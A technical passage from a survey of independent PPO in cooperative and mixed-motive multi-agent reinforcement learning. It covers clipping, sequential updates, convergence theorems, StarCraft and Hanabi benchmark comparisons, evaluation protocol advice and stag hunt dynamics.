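In experiments on StarCraft maps with different numbers of agents and the same clip range of 0.1, the summed policy change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. Sun and colleagues recommend ranges such as 0.08, 0.05 or 0.03 for maps with 10 or 27 agents. With a range of 0.01, however, the policies of teams of five and eight agents changed too little per update for the teams to learn effectively. Clipping did not strictly enforce these limits, since some probability ratios passed 1.2 with a range of 0.1 and reached 1.6 with a range of 0.3.

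Clipping the joint ratio gave better results than clipping individual ratios, even with 27 agents. Sun and colleagues suggest that dividing the permitted change equally may be inefficient, but they don't determine the best division. An equal division also requires every agent to know how many others are learning, and agents that learn after deployment may not know this.

### When exactly one agent should act

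The two-agent game shows both what small steps achieve and what they can't. If the agents act with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

2p(1 − q) + 2q(1 − p) − pq = 2p + 2q − 5pq

Suppose neither agent acts at first. Each correctly estimates that acting would raise the reward from 0 to 2 if the other still did not act. If both start acting with certainty, the reward drops to −1. If both raise their probability of acting only to 0.1, it rises to 0.35. The harm comes from the term 5pq, where p and q are the two probabilities. This term is a product of two changes, so it is tiny when both are small. For the same reason, small simultaneous updates are usually safe when agents share a reward.

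Now suppose the agents share one network and receive identical inputs. They then always have the same probability of acting, and the expected reward becomes 4p − 5p²:

| p | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |

The slope is 4 − 10p, so learning raises p from 0 and stops at 0.4, where the reward is 0.8, the highest a shared policy can get. Separate policies can get 2 if one agent always acts and the other never does.

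It is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to act with probability 0.4, since acting and holding back both give an expected reward of 0.8 against a partner that acts 40% of the time. But this equilibrium is unstable for agents with separate policies. The slope of expected reward is 2 − 5q with respect to the first agent's probability p, and 2 − 5p with respect to its partner's probability q. If p = 0.41 and q = 0.39, the slopes are +0.05 and −0.05, so p rises and q falls until only one agent acts. Random differences between the agents' samples are enough to start this divergence.

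The game has two optimal joint actions, and either agent can be the one that acts. Garrido-Merchán points out that modelling a team as a single planner gives the correct optimal value but does not show which of several optimal joint actions each agent will pick. Independent learners have to settle on one during training.

Agent identifiers also let a shared network settle which agent acts. If each agent's input includes its own number, the network can learn a high probability of acting for agent 1 and a low one for agent 2, with the same weights. The identifier alone doesn't produce this division. If the network starts with exactly equal probabilities for both agents and receives exactly equal gradients, the probabilities stay equal. In practice, random initial weights and sampling noise create a small difference, which then grows as it does with separate policies, so which agent ends up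 acting is arbitrary.

Any other lasting difference between the agents' inputs can serve the same purpose. In a repeated version of the game, the agents could randomise until exactly one acts. That agent would then keep acting and the other would keep holding back. Two identical networks could follow this rule if each received its own past actions and the team's rewards as inputs.

Requiring every agent to use the same policy can sharply lower the achievable reward as the team grows. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider a game with an even number n of agents, each of which picks 0 or 1. The team gets 1 if the first half all pick one number and the second half all pick the other, and 0 otherwise. The best joint policy earns 1, but the best identical policy has every agent pick each number with probability 1/2,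 which earns 2/2ⁿ on average, or about 0.002 with ten agents. Kuba and colleagues present this as a drawback of parameter sharing, but their proof assumes that every agent has the same action probabilities. A shared network with agent identifiers can represent the best policy, so the result doesn't apply to it.

### Sequential updates

Kuba and colleagues also give an example where simultaneous updates fail even though the agents have separate policies. Two agents each draw a number from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the team's reward is the product of the two numbers. The agents learn only the means, which start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward starts at −0.0625. Each agent may change its policy by a KL divergence of up to 0.5, which lets it shift its mean by up to 1.

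The first agent raises its mean to 0.75 because the second agent's mean is positive, while the second lowers its mean to −0.75 because the first agent's mean is negative. Either change alone would raise the expected reward to 0.1875, but together they lower it to −0.5625. If the second agent instead updates only after seeing the first agent's new mean, it raises its own to 1.25, and the expected reward becomes 0.94.

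A shift of 1 is large here, so this result is consistent with the argument for small updates. Small simultaneous steps improve the reward, but from this starting point both means shrink towards zero and the expected reward stops at 0. As in the game where one agent should act, small steps prevent the loss but can lead to a point far from the best.

Sequential updates rest on a result called multi-agent advantage decomposition. For two agents it is

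A(s, a₁, a₂) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂)

A₁ is the advantage of the first agent's action, averaged over what the second might do. A₂ is the further advantage of the second agent's action, given the first's. If each agent in the two-agent game acts with probability 0.3, the expected reward is 0.75. The first agent's advantage for acting is 1.1 − 0.75 = 0.35. Given that it acts, the second agent's advantage is 2 − 1.1 = 0.9 for holding back and −1 − 1.1 = −2.1 for acting. The joint advantage when the first acts and the second holds back is 0.35 + 0.9 = 1.25, which equals 2 − 0.75. Independent learners would each use only the 0.35 advantage for acting, so both would act more.

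Heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO) applies this to whole policies. The agents update one after another in random order, and each multiplies the joint advantage by the probability ratios of the agents that have already updated. If the first agent raises its probability of acting from 0.3 to 0.36, the second agent's benefit from acting falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and its update uses the lower figure. Once the first agent's probability passes 0.4, the second agent's probability of acting starts to fall, so updating in turn also breaks the tie. The related HATRPO algorithm uses TRPO's limit on KL divergence instead of clipping. MACPO, a method for tasks with safety limits, builds on the same updates.

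The theorem of Kuba and colleagues states that the team's expected return never decreases from one iteration to the next, but it has demanding requirements:

- All agents share one reward and see the full state, and the sets of states and actions are finite.
- Every policy gives every action at least some small minimum probability.
- The algorithm knows the exact advantage of every joint action in every state.
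- Each agent in turn finds the exact maximum of its objective, which includes a penalty for the largest KL divergence in any state.

Given the decomposition, the proof is short. An agent that leaves its policy unchanged scores zero on its objective, so its best choice never scores below zero. The sum of all agents' scores is a lower bound on the improvement in the team's return. If every update order also keeps a fixed positive probability, any joint policy the process converges to is a Nash equilibrium.

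The penalty's weight is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage, or 39,600 times that advantage at γ = 0.99. Exact updates with this penalty would typically be tiny. HATRPO and HAPPO therefore replace the penalty with a limit on average divergence or with clipping, and they estimate advantages from samples with neural networks. The theorem doesn't cover either algorithm in this practical form. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) partly addresses this by showing that HAPPO's clipped objective fits a broader framework with its own guarantees. That result concerns the objective itself, which a neural network trained on samples can maximise only approximately.

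HAPPO needs a joint advantage and information about the other agents' updates, so it isn't an independent method. Kuba and colleagues compared it with independent PPO and MAPPO on simulated robots in which each body part is an agent. HAPPO and HATRPO scored higher, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. But the independent PPO and MAPPO agents shared parameters while the HAPPO agents had separate networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating agents one at a time. On three StarCraft maps, HAPPO, HATRPO and MAPPO all reached a 100% win rate.

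### What the convergence theorems cover

Independent learners provably converge in some classes of games. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) studies games that have a potential, a single function Φ of all agents' policies. When only one agent changes its policy, that agent's return changes by the same amount as Φ. Every game with a common reward has a potential, because the common return can serve as Φ.

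In such a game, the gradient of an agent's return with respect to its own policy is also the gradient of Φ with respect to that policy. Agents that all follow their own gradients at once are therefore performing gradient ascent on Φ. Leonardos and colleagues prove that the agents come within ε of a Nash equilibrium after a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε² with exact gradients, or 1/ε⁶ with gradients estimated from samples.

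These results don't cover PPO with neural networks, because they assume that each agent sees the full state, stores a separate probability for every action in every state, and takes plain gradient steps with no critic or clipping. The proof for exact gradients uses a step size of (1 − γ)³ / (2nγA), where n is the number of agents and A is the largest number of actions any agent has. For five agents with ten actions each and γ = 0.99, the step size is about 10⁻⁸.

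The equilibrium also need not be a good one. Leonardos and colleagues note that the agents reach a point where Φ is flat, not necessarily its maximum. In games with individual rewards, even the maximum of Φ can be bad for everyone. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, has a potential. With the payoffs used earlier, Φ is 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 if one player defects and 3 for mutual defection. These differences match what a player gains by defecting, which is 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Climbing Φ therefore leads to mutual defection, so the theorem guarantees a welfare of 2, the lowest of any outcome, when mutual cooperation would give 6.

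A game can lack a potential even if each of its states has one. Leonardos and colleagues describe a game with two states in which player A receives 2 per step in one state and player B receives 2 per step in the other. Each player picks 0 or 1, and the state switches if the picks differ. The picks don't affect the immediate reward, so each state on its own trivially has a potential. But the player receiving the reward wants the picks to match and the other wants them to differ, so the game as a whole is pure conflict and has no potential.

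Small steps do not guarantee that independent learners converge when their interests are directly opposed. In matching pennies, the first player wins if two coins differ and the second wins if they match. Let x and y be the amounts by which the first and second players' probabilities of heads exceed one half. The second player's expected payoff is proportional to xy, so the first player tries to lower xy and the second tries to raise it. With equal step sizes η, a simultaneous update changes x to x − ηy and y to y + ηx. This multiplies x² + y² by 1 + η², so the players circle the equilibrium at x = y = 0 and drift away from it, more slowly when η is smaller, until their probabilities reach 0 or 1.

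Daskalakis and colleagues prove convergence for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, if one player learns much more slowly than the other. The fast player then stays close to its best response, and the slow player in effect learns to do well against an opponent that always adapts. For a target error of 0.1, the theorem's learning rates differ by a factor of about 30,000, up to constants. The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only on average over training, so its final policy may still be poor.

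Each player gets the same return in every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, so settling on the wrong one isn't a concern. But the theorem doesn't cover PPO with neural networks either, because it again assumes a stored probability for every state and action. Daskalakis and colleagues list function approximation and actor-critic methods as future work. The players must also agree in advance on who learns slowly, whereas independent PPO usually gives all agents the same learning rate.

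There is no general convergence guarantee for general-sum games, where agents' interests may only partly conflict. Daskalakis and colleagues cite a result that independent policy gradients can fail to converge in linear-quadratic games, even when they start near an equilibrium. These games are a standard class of control problems with simple dynamics and no neural networks. Garrido-Merchán's monograph also lists impossibility results for uncoupled learning, in which no agent's update rule depends on the others' payoffs. According to these results, no such rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game.

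A flat learning curve is weak evidence that independent PPO agents have reached an equilibrium in a mixed-motive game. A more direct test is to freeze every agent's policy but one and keep training that one. If that agent's return rises clearly, the agents were not at an equilibrium. If it doesn't, they may be at one, or PPO may have failed to find a better policy.

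## Results on tasks with a shared reward

The convergence theorems don't cover independent PPO with neural networks, so the evidence for using it as a baseline comes from experiments. In most of these experiments the agents share a reward, so a low score means that they failed to learn or to coordinate.

### The 2020 StarCraft study

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested independent PPO on 16 maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). Each agent controls one unit, and the team fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. Most map names list the units on each side. In 6h_vs_8z, for example, six hydralisks fight eight zealots. On the corridor map, six zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 zerglings can't surround them.

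After 10 million steps, independent PPO's median win rate on corridor was 80%, compared with 0% for MAPPO. On 6h_vs_8z, it was 60%, compared with 8.95% for MAPPO, and on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, it was 90%, compared with 80%. Independent PPO also beat QMIX on these three maps. QMIX, a leading method at the time, learns an action value for each agent and trains a central network to combine these into a value for the team.

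Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tuned their settings only lightly for each map. The three hard maps above had identical settings except for the minibatch size, which in effect varied with the number of agents. Separate tuning therefore doesn't explain the scores on these maps.

The MAPPO figures are weaker evidence because Schroeder de Witt and colleagues took them from an anonymous concurrent paper. They also ran a comparison in their own code, giving the critic the full state instead of the agent's observation. This version did substantially worse on a selection of hard maps. This test is better controlled, but it covers only one way of building a centralised critic.

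### Clipping and non-stationarity

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed clipping from independent PPO on six maps to find out why it did better than earlier independent actor-critic methods. With neither policy clipping nor value clipping, the agents performed poorly on all six. Policy clipping was essential, while value clipping improved results further on only some maps, such as corridor and MMM2.

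Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that the unclipped version still performed worse than the clipped one when they lowered its learning rate. They tried this because clipping makes the policy change more slowly, and a lower learning rate might have had the same effect.

They suggest that clipping "might mitigate certain forms of environment non-stationarity" by suppressing catastrophic updates. The results fit this explanation, because an agent that changes less in each update makes its teammates' data less out of date. But the experiments did not measure non-stationarity. Clipping also matters when only one agent is learning, as in Schulman and colleagues' robot tests, so the algorithm would probably need it in a team even if it did not reduce non-stationarity.

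A better test would be to train one agent with and without clipping, first among teammates with frozen policies and then among teammates that are learning. If clipping helped much more in the second case, non-stationarity would be the likely reason.

Yu and colleagues' experiments with MAPPO provide indirect evidence. A clip range of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps, but the final win rates were consistently high and varied less between runs. Ranges of 0.2 and above often produced worse policies, although 0.2 is a common choice for single agents. These results, and the finding that multi-agent PPO tolerates less data reuse, suggest that learning in a team requires smaller updates. Yu and colleagues also offer non-stationarity only as a hypothesis for why. StarCraft battles differ from single-agent tasks in many other ways that could favour smaller updates.

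### The comparison with a tuned MAPPO

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 23 StarCraft maps, using the same codebase and parameter sharing for both methods. They did six training runs per map, each with a different random seed. The table gives median win rates in percent from both studies. In the 2022 MAPPO column, the critic's input combines the state with the agent's own observation and leaves out duplicate features.

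| Map | Independent PPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | Independent PPO, 2022 | MAPPO, 2022 | QMIX, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 8.95 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |

MAPPO went from never winning on corridor to almost always winning, although its basic algorithm stayed the same. Its median win rate was within four percentage points of independent PPO's on 22 of the 23 maps. The exception was 27m_vs_30m, where MAPPO won 93.8% of games and independent PPO won 69.5%. With 27 agents, each one sees only a small part of the battle, so a critic that sees all of it may be more useful.

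Independent PPO's large lead in 2020 was therefore probably due to how MAPPO was implemented and tuned at the time. But the later results show that most of these maps don't require a centralised critic. Independent PPO did at least as well as QMIX on 21 of the 23 maps, even though Yu and colleagues gave QMIX an equally large hyperparameter search and the same number of training steps.

The choices that mattered most for MAPPO were the critic's input, the number of passes over the data, the clip range, the batch size and whether the critic's targets were standardised. The critic's input may explain part of the 2020 result, since MAPPO did worse on the harder maps when the critic received the benchmark's own state without the agent's observation. On nearly every task they tried, Yu and colleagues found a threshold batch size below which the final policies were poor. Batches much larger than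 the threshold could waste training steps without improving the result. They ran all these tests only with MAPPO, so the recommendations may not carry over to independent PPO.

The medians also don't show failed runs. On 6h_vs_8z, independent PPO had a median win rate of 84.4%, but its standard deviation was 33.3 points, compared with 3.7 for MAPPO. Six runs would have about that much spread if five won 84% of their games and one won almost none. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, however, MAPPO was less reliable, with a standard deviation of 34.0 points, compared with 19.1 for independent PPO.

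MAPPO has a clearer advantage in the card game Hanabi, where players have to work out their own cards from their partners' hints and plays. A perfect score is 25.

| Players | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 24.00 | 23.25 | 22.52 | 20.75 |
| MAPPO | 23.89 | 23.77 | 23.57 | 23.04 |

MAPPO's critic also sees the player's own cards, and MAPPO's lead over independent PPO grew with the number of players. Part of this lead arose because independent PPO could learn to play nearly as well but did so less consistently. With five players, MAPPO's average score was 2.29 points higher, but its best seed scored only 0.62 points higher (23.16 against 22.54). These averages come from as few as three seeds, because a single run can take 10 billion steps.

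### Where independent PPO fell behind

Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks with a shared reward. They tuned each algorithm on one task per environment, using three seeds per setting, and then used the best settings for five new training runs on every task in that environment. In the results below, all agents share networks, and each receives its own identity as an input.

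Besides StarCraft, the tasks include a warehouse and a foraging game. In the warehouse, robots fetch shelves, see only the 3 × 3 area around them and get a reward only for a completed delivery. In the foraging game, agents collect food, and some items need several agents at once. The table gives average returns at the best point in training. The last column shows results for independent A2C, a simpler actor-critic method that makes one update per batch without clipping.

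| Task | Independent PPO | MAPPO | Independent A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 3s5z | 13.36 | 20.39 | 18.56 |
| StarCraft MMM2 | 11.37 | 17.78 | 10.70 |
| Tiny warehouse, 2 robots | 20.22 | 21.16 | 8.18 |
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 31.82 | 49.42 | 26.34 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 19.78 | 27.00 | 6.54 |
| Foraging, 10 × 10 grid, 3 agents, short sight | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, 4 agents, 5 items | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

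The warehouse results fit the usual argument for a centralised critic. Papoudakis and colleagues explain that four robots must coordinate to avoid getting stuck in the narrow passages, while two robots rarely block each other. A critic whose input covers only nine squares can't distinguish a delivery that failed because of its own robot's route from one that failed because of a jam further along. With two robots, the difference between independent PPO and MAPPO was not statistically significant.

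In the foraging tasks, MAPPO did about as badly as independent PPO, so a lack of central information was not the problem. Independent A2C beat both. The cause may be PPO's extra updates on each batch or its settings, which Papoudakis and colleagues chose on a single foraging task.

The result on 3s5z is harder to explain. Independent PPO did clearly worse than MAPPO in Papoudakis and colleagues' experiments, even though they tuned the settings on this map and trained for 40 million steps. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on the same map, both algorithms had a median win rate of 96.9%. Independent PPO can evidently learn this task, so the shortfall probably comes from the implementation or the range of settings tried.

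Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, also found tasks where independent PPO did worse than MAPPO:

- In Simple Reference, each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only the other agent knows, so they must communicate. Independent PPO ended with a lower score. MAPPO did well without any memory in its policy, so a good memoryless policy exists, and independent PPO did not find it.
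- In a cooperative version of Space Invaders, both players receive the sum of their rewards. MAPPO scored highest. Lee and colleagues suggest that the team reward is noisy for an independent learner, which can receive a large reward for doing nothing. But when they gave independent Q-learners individual rewards instead, those agents did no better.
- In Simple Tag, three predators share a reward for catching a faster prey, which is also learning. Independent PPO's predators did not learn to trap it together, while MAPPO's did. The game as a whole does not have a common reward, since the prey's interests oppose the predators'.

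Lee and colleagues used default settings throughout. The main settings were nearly the same for the two PPO methods, but their code came from different libraries. Implementation details greatly changed MAPPO's own results on corridor, so the critic's information may not be the only cause of these gaps.

### Fixed battles and SMACv2

The original StarCraft maps turned out to be a weak test of coordination. On each map, the same units start in the same positions every time. If a game's start and rules have no randomness, an optimal team can play a fixed sequence of actions without observing the game. StarCraft battles have some randomness, so Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested how close the battles come to this extreme by training "open-loop" policies, whose only inputs were the agent's identity and the number of steps since the start of the battle.

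On 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane, MAPPO's open-loop policies won as often as ordinary ones. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, the open-loop policies did clearly worse but still had high win rates. Ellis and colleagues could train a reasonable open-loop policy with either MAPPO or QMIX on all but four maps.

An agent that follows a memorised sequence doesn't need to react to its teammates, because they will be in roughly the same places at the same time in every battle. Its critic can also predict the return fairly well without information about them. In a related test, Ellis and colleagues hid all information except the time step and tried to reconstruct QMIX's estimate of the team's value. The typical error was only 5–10% of the average value for most of the episode. This is a likely reason independent PPO and MAPPO did equally well on so many of the maps.

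The four maps that open-loop policies could not learn were 5m_vs_6m, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The last three are the hard maps from the 2020 comparison, so memorised sequences do not explain independent PPO's success there. Those maps may still involve little hidden information. Ellis and colleagues point out that units in the original benchmark see further than they can shoot and start close together, so each agent usually sees most of what it needs.

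SMACv2 makes three changes to SMAC. It draws each team's unit types at random. It randomises the starting positions, so in some battles the two armies start on opposite sides and in others the enemy surrounds the team. It also uses each unit type's real sight range and nearly always its real attack range. SMACv2 is partly meant to prevent memorisation, and that worked, since open-loop policies failed on every new map.

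Independent PPO and MAPPO performed "nearly identically" in Ellis and colleagues' experiments, which used three seeds and 10 million steps. Both won roughly half their games when the armies were equal in size, and very few when 20 agents faced 23 enemies. Randomness alone doesn't give a centralised critic an advantage if each agent can still see what matters for its own decisions.

Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version in which agents must rely on one another for information. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range, but the others may never see it. In the strictest setting, both MAPPO and QMIX had low win rates. Ellis and colleagues did not report results for independent PPO on this version, although it is the one most likely to show a difference between the two kinds of critic.

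### Scores from 2025 and 2026

More recent SMACv2 results show a gap in larger teams. In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao and Xie (2025) trained independent PPO, MAPPO and several other methods in one framework, using five seeds and 10 million steps. Their own method, MACA, uses a centralised critic to estimate how much single agents, groups of related agents and the whole team contributed to the reward. The table gives mean win rates in percent. Protoss, Terran and Zerg are StarCraft's three factions.

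| SMACv2 task | Independent PPO | MAPPO | MACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 vs 5 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 79.0 |
| Terran, 5 vs 5 | 57.7 | 50.5 | 74.4 |
| Zerg, 5 vs 5 | 37.5 | 42.3 | 63.4 |
| Protoss, 10 vs 10 | 38.0 | 53.0 | 75.8 |
| Terran, 10 vs 10 | 34.7 | 40.0 | 75.0 |
| Zerg, 10 vs 10 | 21.8 | 39.8 | 62.9 |

With five agents, independent PPO and MAPPO both average 49.8%. With ten, independent PPO averages 31.5% and MAPPO 44.3%. MAPPO's lead also grew with the number of players in Hanabi. Ellis and colleagues, however, found the two methods nearly identical. The discrepancy may be due to different code, different settings or the small number of seeds.

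HAPPO, which updates its agents one after another, did worse than independent PPO on all three ten-agent tasks, winning between 17.5% and 21.7% of its games. On the five original StarCraft maps that Zhao and Xie tested, independent PPO won between 78% and 99.5% of its games, so those maps leave little room to show an improvement.

A centralised critic doesn't always help. *TABX* (2026) introduces a fast battle simulator. Independent PPO and MAPPO both did well in most of its scenarios, and independent PPO was ahead in three of them (crossfire, vsrangers and ambush). The paper's suggested explanation is that centralised critics can generalise poorly or give misleading value estimates in some settings.

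Independent PPO's results also depend on the reward. In the sparse-reward experiments in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), it won no battles on 3m, 2s3z or 6h_vs_8z. In 2020, it had won every game on 3m with the benchmark's usual reward, which also gives credit for damaging the enemy. For SMACv2, the text of the 2025 paper calls independent PPO's success rate non-trivial, but a figure caption calls its win rate effectively zero, so the result there is unclear.

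Researchers have extended the criticism of StarCraft to other benchmarks. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) argues that agents which train together may learn arbitrary conventions instead of reasoning from what they observe, and that such conventions are a sign of a badly designed benchmark. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) uses independent PPO and MAPPO to investigate the same problem in 37 scenarios, including Hanabi, cooking games and simulated robots. A high score for independent PPO can therefore mean that it learned to coordinate, or that the task required little coordination.

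### What a fair comparison needs

A new method can beat independent PPO because it is better or because its developers took more care with it than with the baseline. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) analysed how published studies evaluate their methods and proposed a standard protocol to make results easier to compare and replicate. Other work on evaluation, including some from single-agent learning, gives more specific advice.

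Every method should get the same tuning budget. The checklist in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) includes stating this budget and justifying any difference between methods. *Certifying cooperation* (2026) gives each algorithm 75 trials on each of three sets of tasks, with four seeds per trial. For five algorithms, this comes to 4,500 training runs before the final experiments.

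Smaller hyperparameter searches can give misleading rankings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that, in continuous control, the ranking of algorithms still depended on the tuning budget even after their scores had begun to level off. Lee and colleagues used default settings for everything, so no method was tuned more than another, but the defaults may suit some methods better than others.

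The final scores should also come from new seeds. Suppose 75 settings all have a true win rate of 50%, and chance shifts each measured average by about 5 points. The best of the 75 will then appear to win about 62% of its games. If a paper reports this score for a new method but tests only one fixed setting of the baseline, the new method will appear 12 points better even though the two are equally good. The checklist therefore recommends separate seeds for tuning and testing, with at least five for tuning.

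The methods being compared should differ only in the feature under test. Papoudakis and colleagues found that parameter sharing raised average returns in every environment except their simplest matrix games, with the largest gains where rewards were sparse. If a new method used shared networks and the baseline used separate ones, the comparison would partly measure the effect of sharing. The same applies to memory, network size and the information available to the agents. For instance, if a new method lets agents exchange messages while acting, comparing it with an independent baseline shows the value of the whole method but not of the learning rule alone.

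Comparisons also differ in how much training data each method gets. Papoudakis and colleagues gave PPO and other methods that discard their data ten times as many steps as methods that store and reuse them. They argue that this is fair when the simulator is fast. Yu and colleagues gave PPO and QMIX the same number of steps on StarCraft. The unequal allowance suits a researcher who is short of computing time, while equal steps suit one whose steps are hard to collect, as with real robots.

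Results are more precise when they average over more seeds. For roughly normal scores, a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. If the standard deviation between runs on one map is 5 points, the interval with three seeds extends about 12 points to either side. *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024), which concerns agents that learn from recorded data, found that five seeds were the most common choice in the papers it surveyed.

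Zhao and Xie compared MAPPO with independent PPO using five seeds. If their standard deviations are across seeds, MAPPO's lead with ten Protoss units is 15 points, give or take about 5, which is probably too large to be due to chance. With ten Terran units its lead is 5.3 points, give or take about 6, so that difference could be due to chance.

Researchers can gain precision by averaging results over tasks and giving an interval for the average. One way to calculate the interval is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly draws a random sample of the existing runs, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the average each time. The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. It reflects the variation between runs on the chosen tasks, but not how the methods would perform on other tasks.

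Returns from tasks with different reward scales need normalising before they can be compared, and the choice of scale affects the result. Papoudakis and colleagues set the worst algorithm on each task to 0 and the best to 1. If returns range from 10 to 20, an algorithm with a return of 18 scores 0.8. Adding an algorithm with a return of 0 raises that score to 0.9, although the first algorithm has not changed. Fixed reference points, such as a random policy and a known good score, avoid this problem.

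On the SMACv2 tasks in Zhao and Xie's table, MAPPO has no average lead over independent PPO with five agents, but it leads by almost 13 points with ten. The averages over all six tasks, 40.7% for independent PPO and 47.0% for MAPPO, hide this more useful finding because they suggest a moderate lead everywhere. Ellis and colleagues also recommend testing on several benchmarks, because all the maps in one benchmark can share a flaw, as the original StarCraft maps did.

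## Why independent learners settle on poor outcomes: two small games

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma each have two agents, two actions per agent and a single step, so one can calculate by hand where independent learning leads. In both games, agents that each improve their own return can end up with less than they could have had, but for different reasons.

### The gradient for an agent with two actions

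Suppose an agent takes action 1 with probability x and action 2 otherwise. Its policy has one parameter θ, with x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The two actions have expected payoffs u₁ and u₂ against the partner's current policy.

The policy gradient multiplies the payoff minus a baseline b by the derivative of log π. That derivative is 1 − x if the agent took action 1 and −x if it took action 2. Averaging over the agent's own choices gives

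x(1 − x)(u₁ − b) − (1 − x)x(u₂ − b) = x(1 − x)(u₁ − u₂)

The baseline cancels, and x(1 − x) is always positive, so the direction of learning depends only on which action currently has the higher expected reward. The factor x(1 − x) affects the speed of learning. It is 0.25 at x = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at x = 0.99, so an agent that almost always takes the same action changes slowly.

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) derives the same rule for REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm without a critic. In this version, each action has its own parameter, and x changes at a rate of 2αx²(1 − x)²(u₁ − u₂), where α is the learning rate.

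PPO moves in the same direction on average. Its first step on each batch is the ordinary policy gradient, and clipping only limits later steps. Rescaling the advantages changes the size of a step but not its sign. The entropy bonus pulls the policy back towards 50%, but weakly. With weight c_H, it balances a payoff difference d only where θ = d/c_H. For c_H = 0.005 and d = 0.5, θ is 100 and x is practically 1.

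The calculation treats the partner's policy as fixed, so it includes the reward an action earns against that policy but not how the action will change what the partner learns.

### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, hunting stag gives a high payoff only if both players do it. Chatterji and Acar use a version in which the players get 5 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. In its mixed equilibrium, each player hunts stag 60% of the time and has an expected payoff of 2.6. Both actions must therefore average 2.6 against such a partner, which determines the other two payoffs. A player that hunts stag alone gets −1, since 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−1) = 2.6. A player that hunts hare while its partner hunts stag gets 3, since 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6.

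| Agent's payoff | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 5 | −1 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3 | 2 |

If the partner chooses stag with probability q, stag earns 5q − (1 − q) = 6q − 1 and hare earns 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2. The difference is 5q − 3, so stag is better only if q is above 60%.

A newly initialised network usually gives all actions roughly equal probabilities. At q = 0.5, hare is better by 0.5, so both agents start to choose stag less often. As q falls, hare's lead grows to 1.5 at q = 0.3 and 3 at q = 0. The agents end up hunting hare for 2 each, although they could have had 5 each by hunting stag together. Independent PPO also settled on hare in Chatterji and Acar's experiments.

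The outcome is less clear when the agents start with different policies. If each agent's starting probability of choosing stag is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, both are above 60% in 16% of cases, which leads to stag, and both are below 60% in 36%, which leads to hare. In the other 48%, one agent moves towards stag while the other moves away, and the result depends on which crosses 60% first. With small plain gradient steps, an agent that starts at 50% needs a partner that starts above about 69% for the pair to reach stag. This threshold can differ somewhat under PPO, because clipping and rescaling change how fast each agent moves.

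*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) calls the set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium its basin of attraction. In a symmetric game with two actions, the equilibrium with the larger basin is the risk-dominant one. Stag is risk-dominant if its threshold is below 50%, and hare if it is above. (A footnote in the paper reverses this test.) Joint stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because both players earn more there. According to Garrido-Merchán, it is an established result that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, not the payoff-dominant one.

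### The stag hunt with a common reward

Now suppose each agent receives the sum of both payoffs. Joint stag then gives 10, joint hare 4 and a mismatch 2. Stag is better by

10q + 2(1 − q) − 2q − 4(1 − q) = 10q − 2

so the threshold falls from 60% to 20%. At q = 0.5, stag is better by 3, and the starting point that led to hare now leads to stag.

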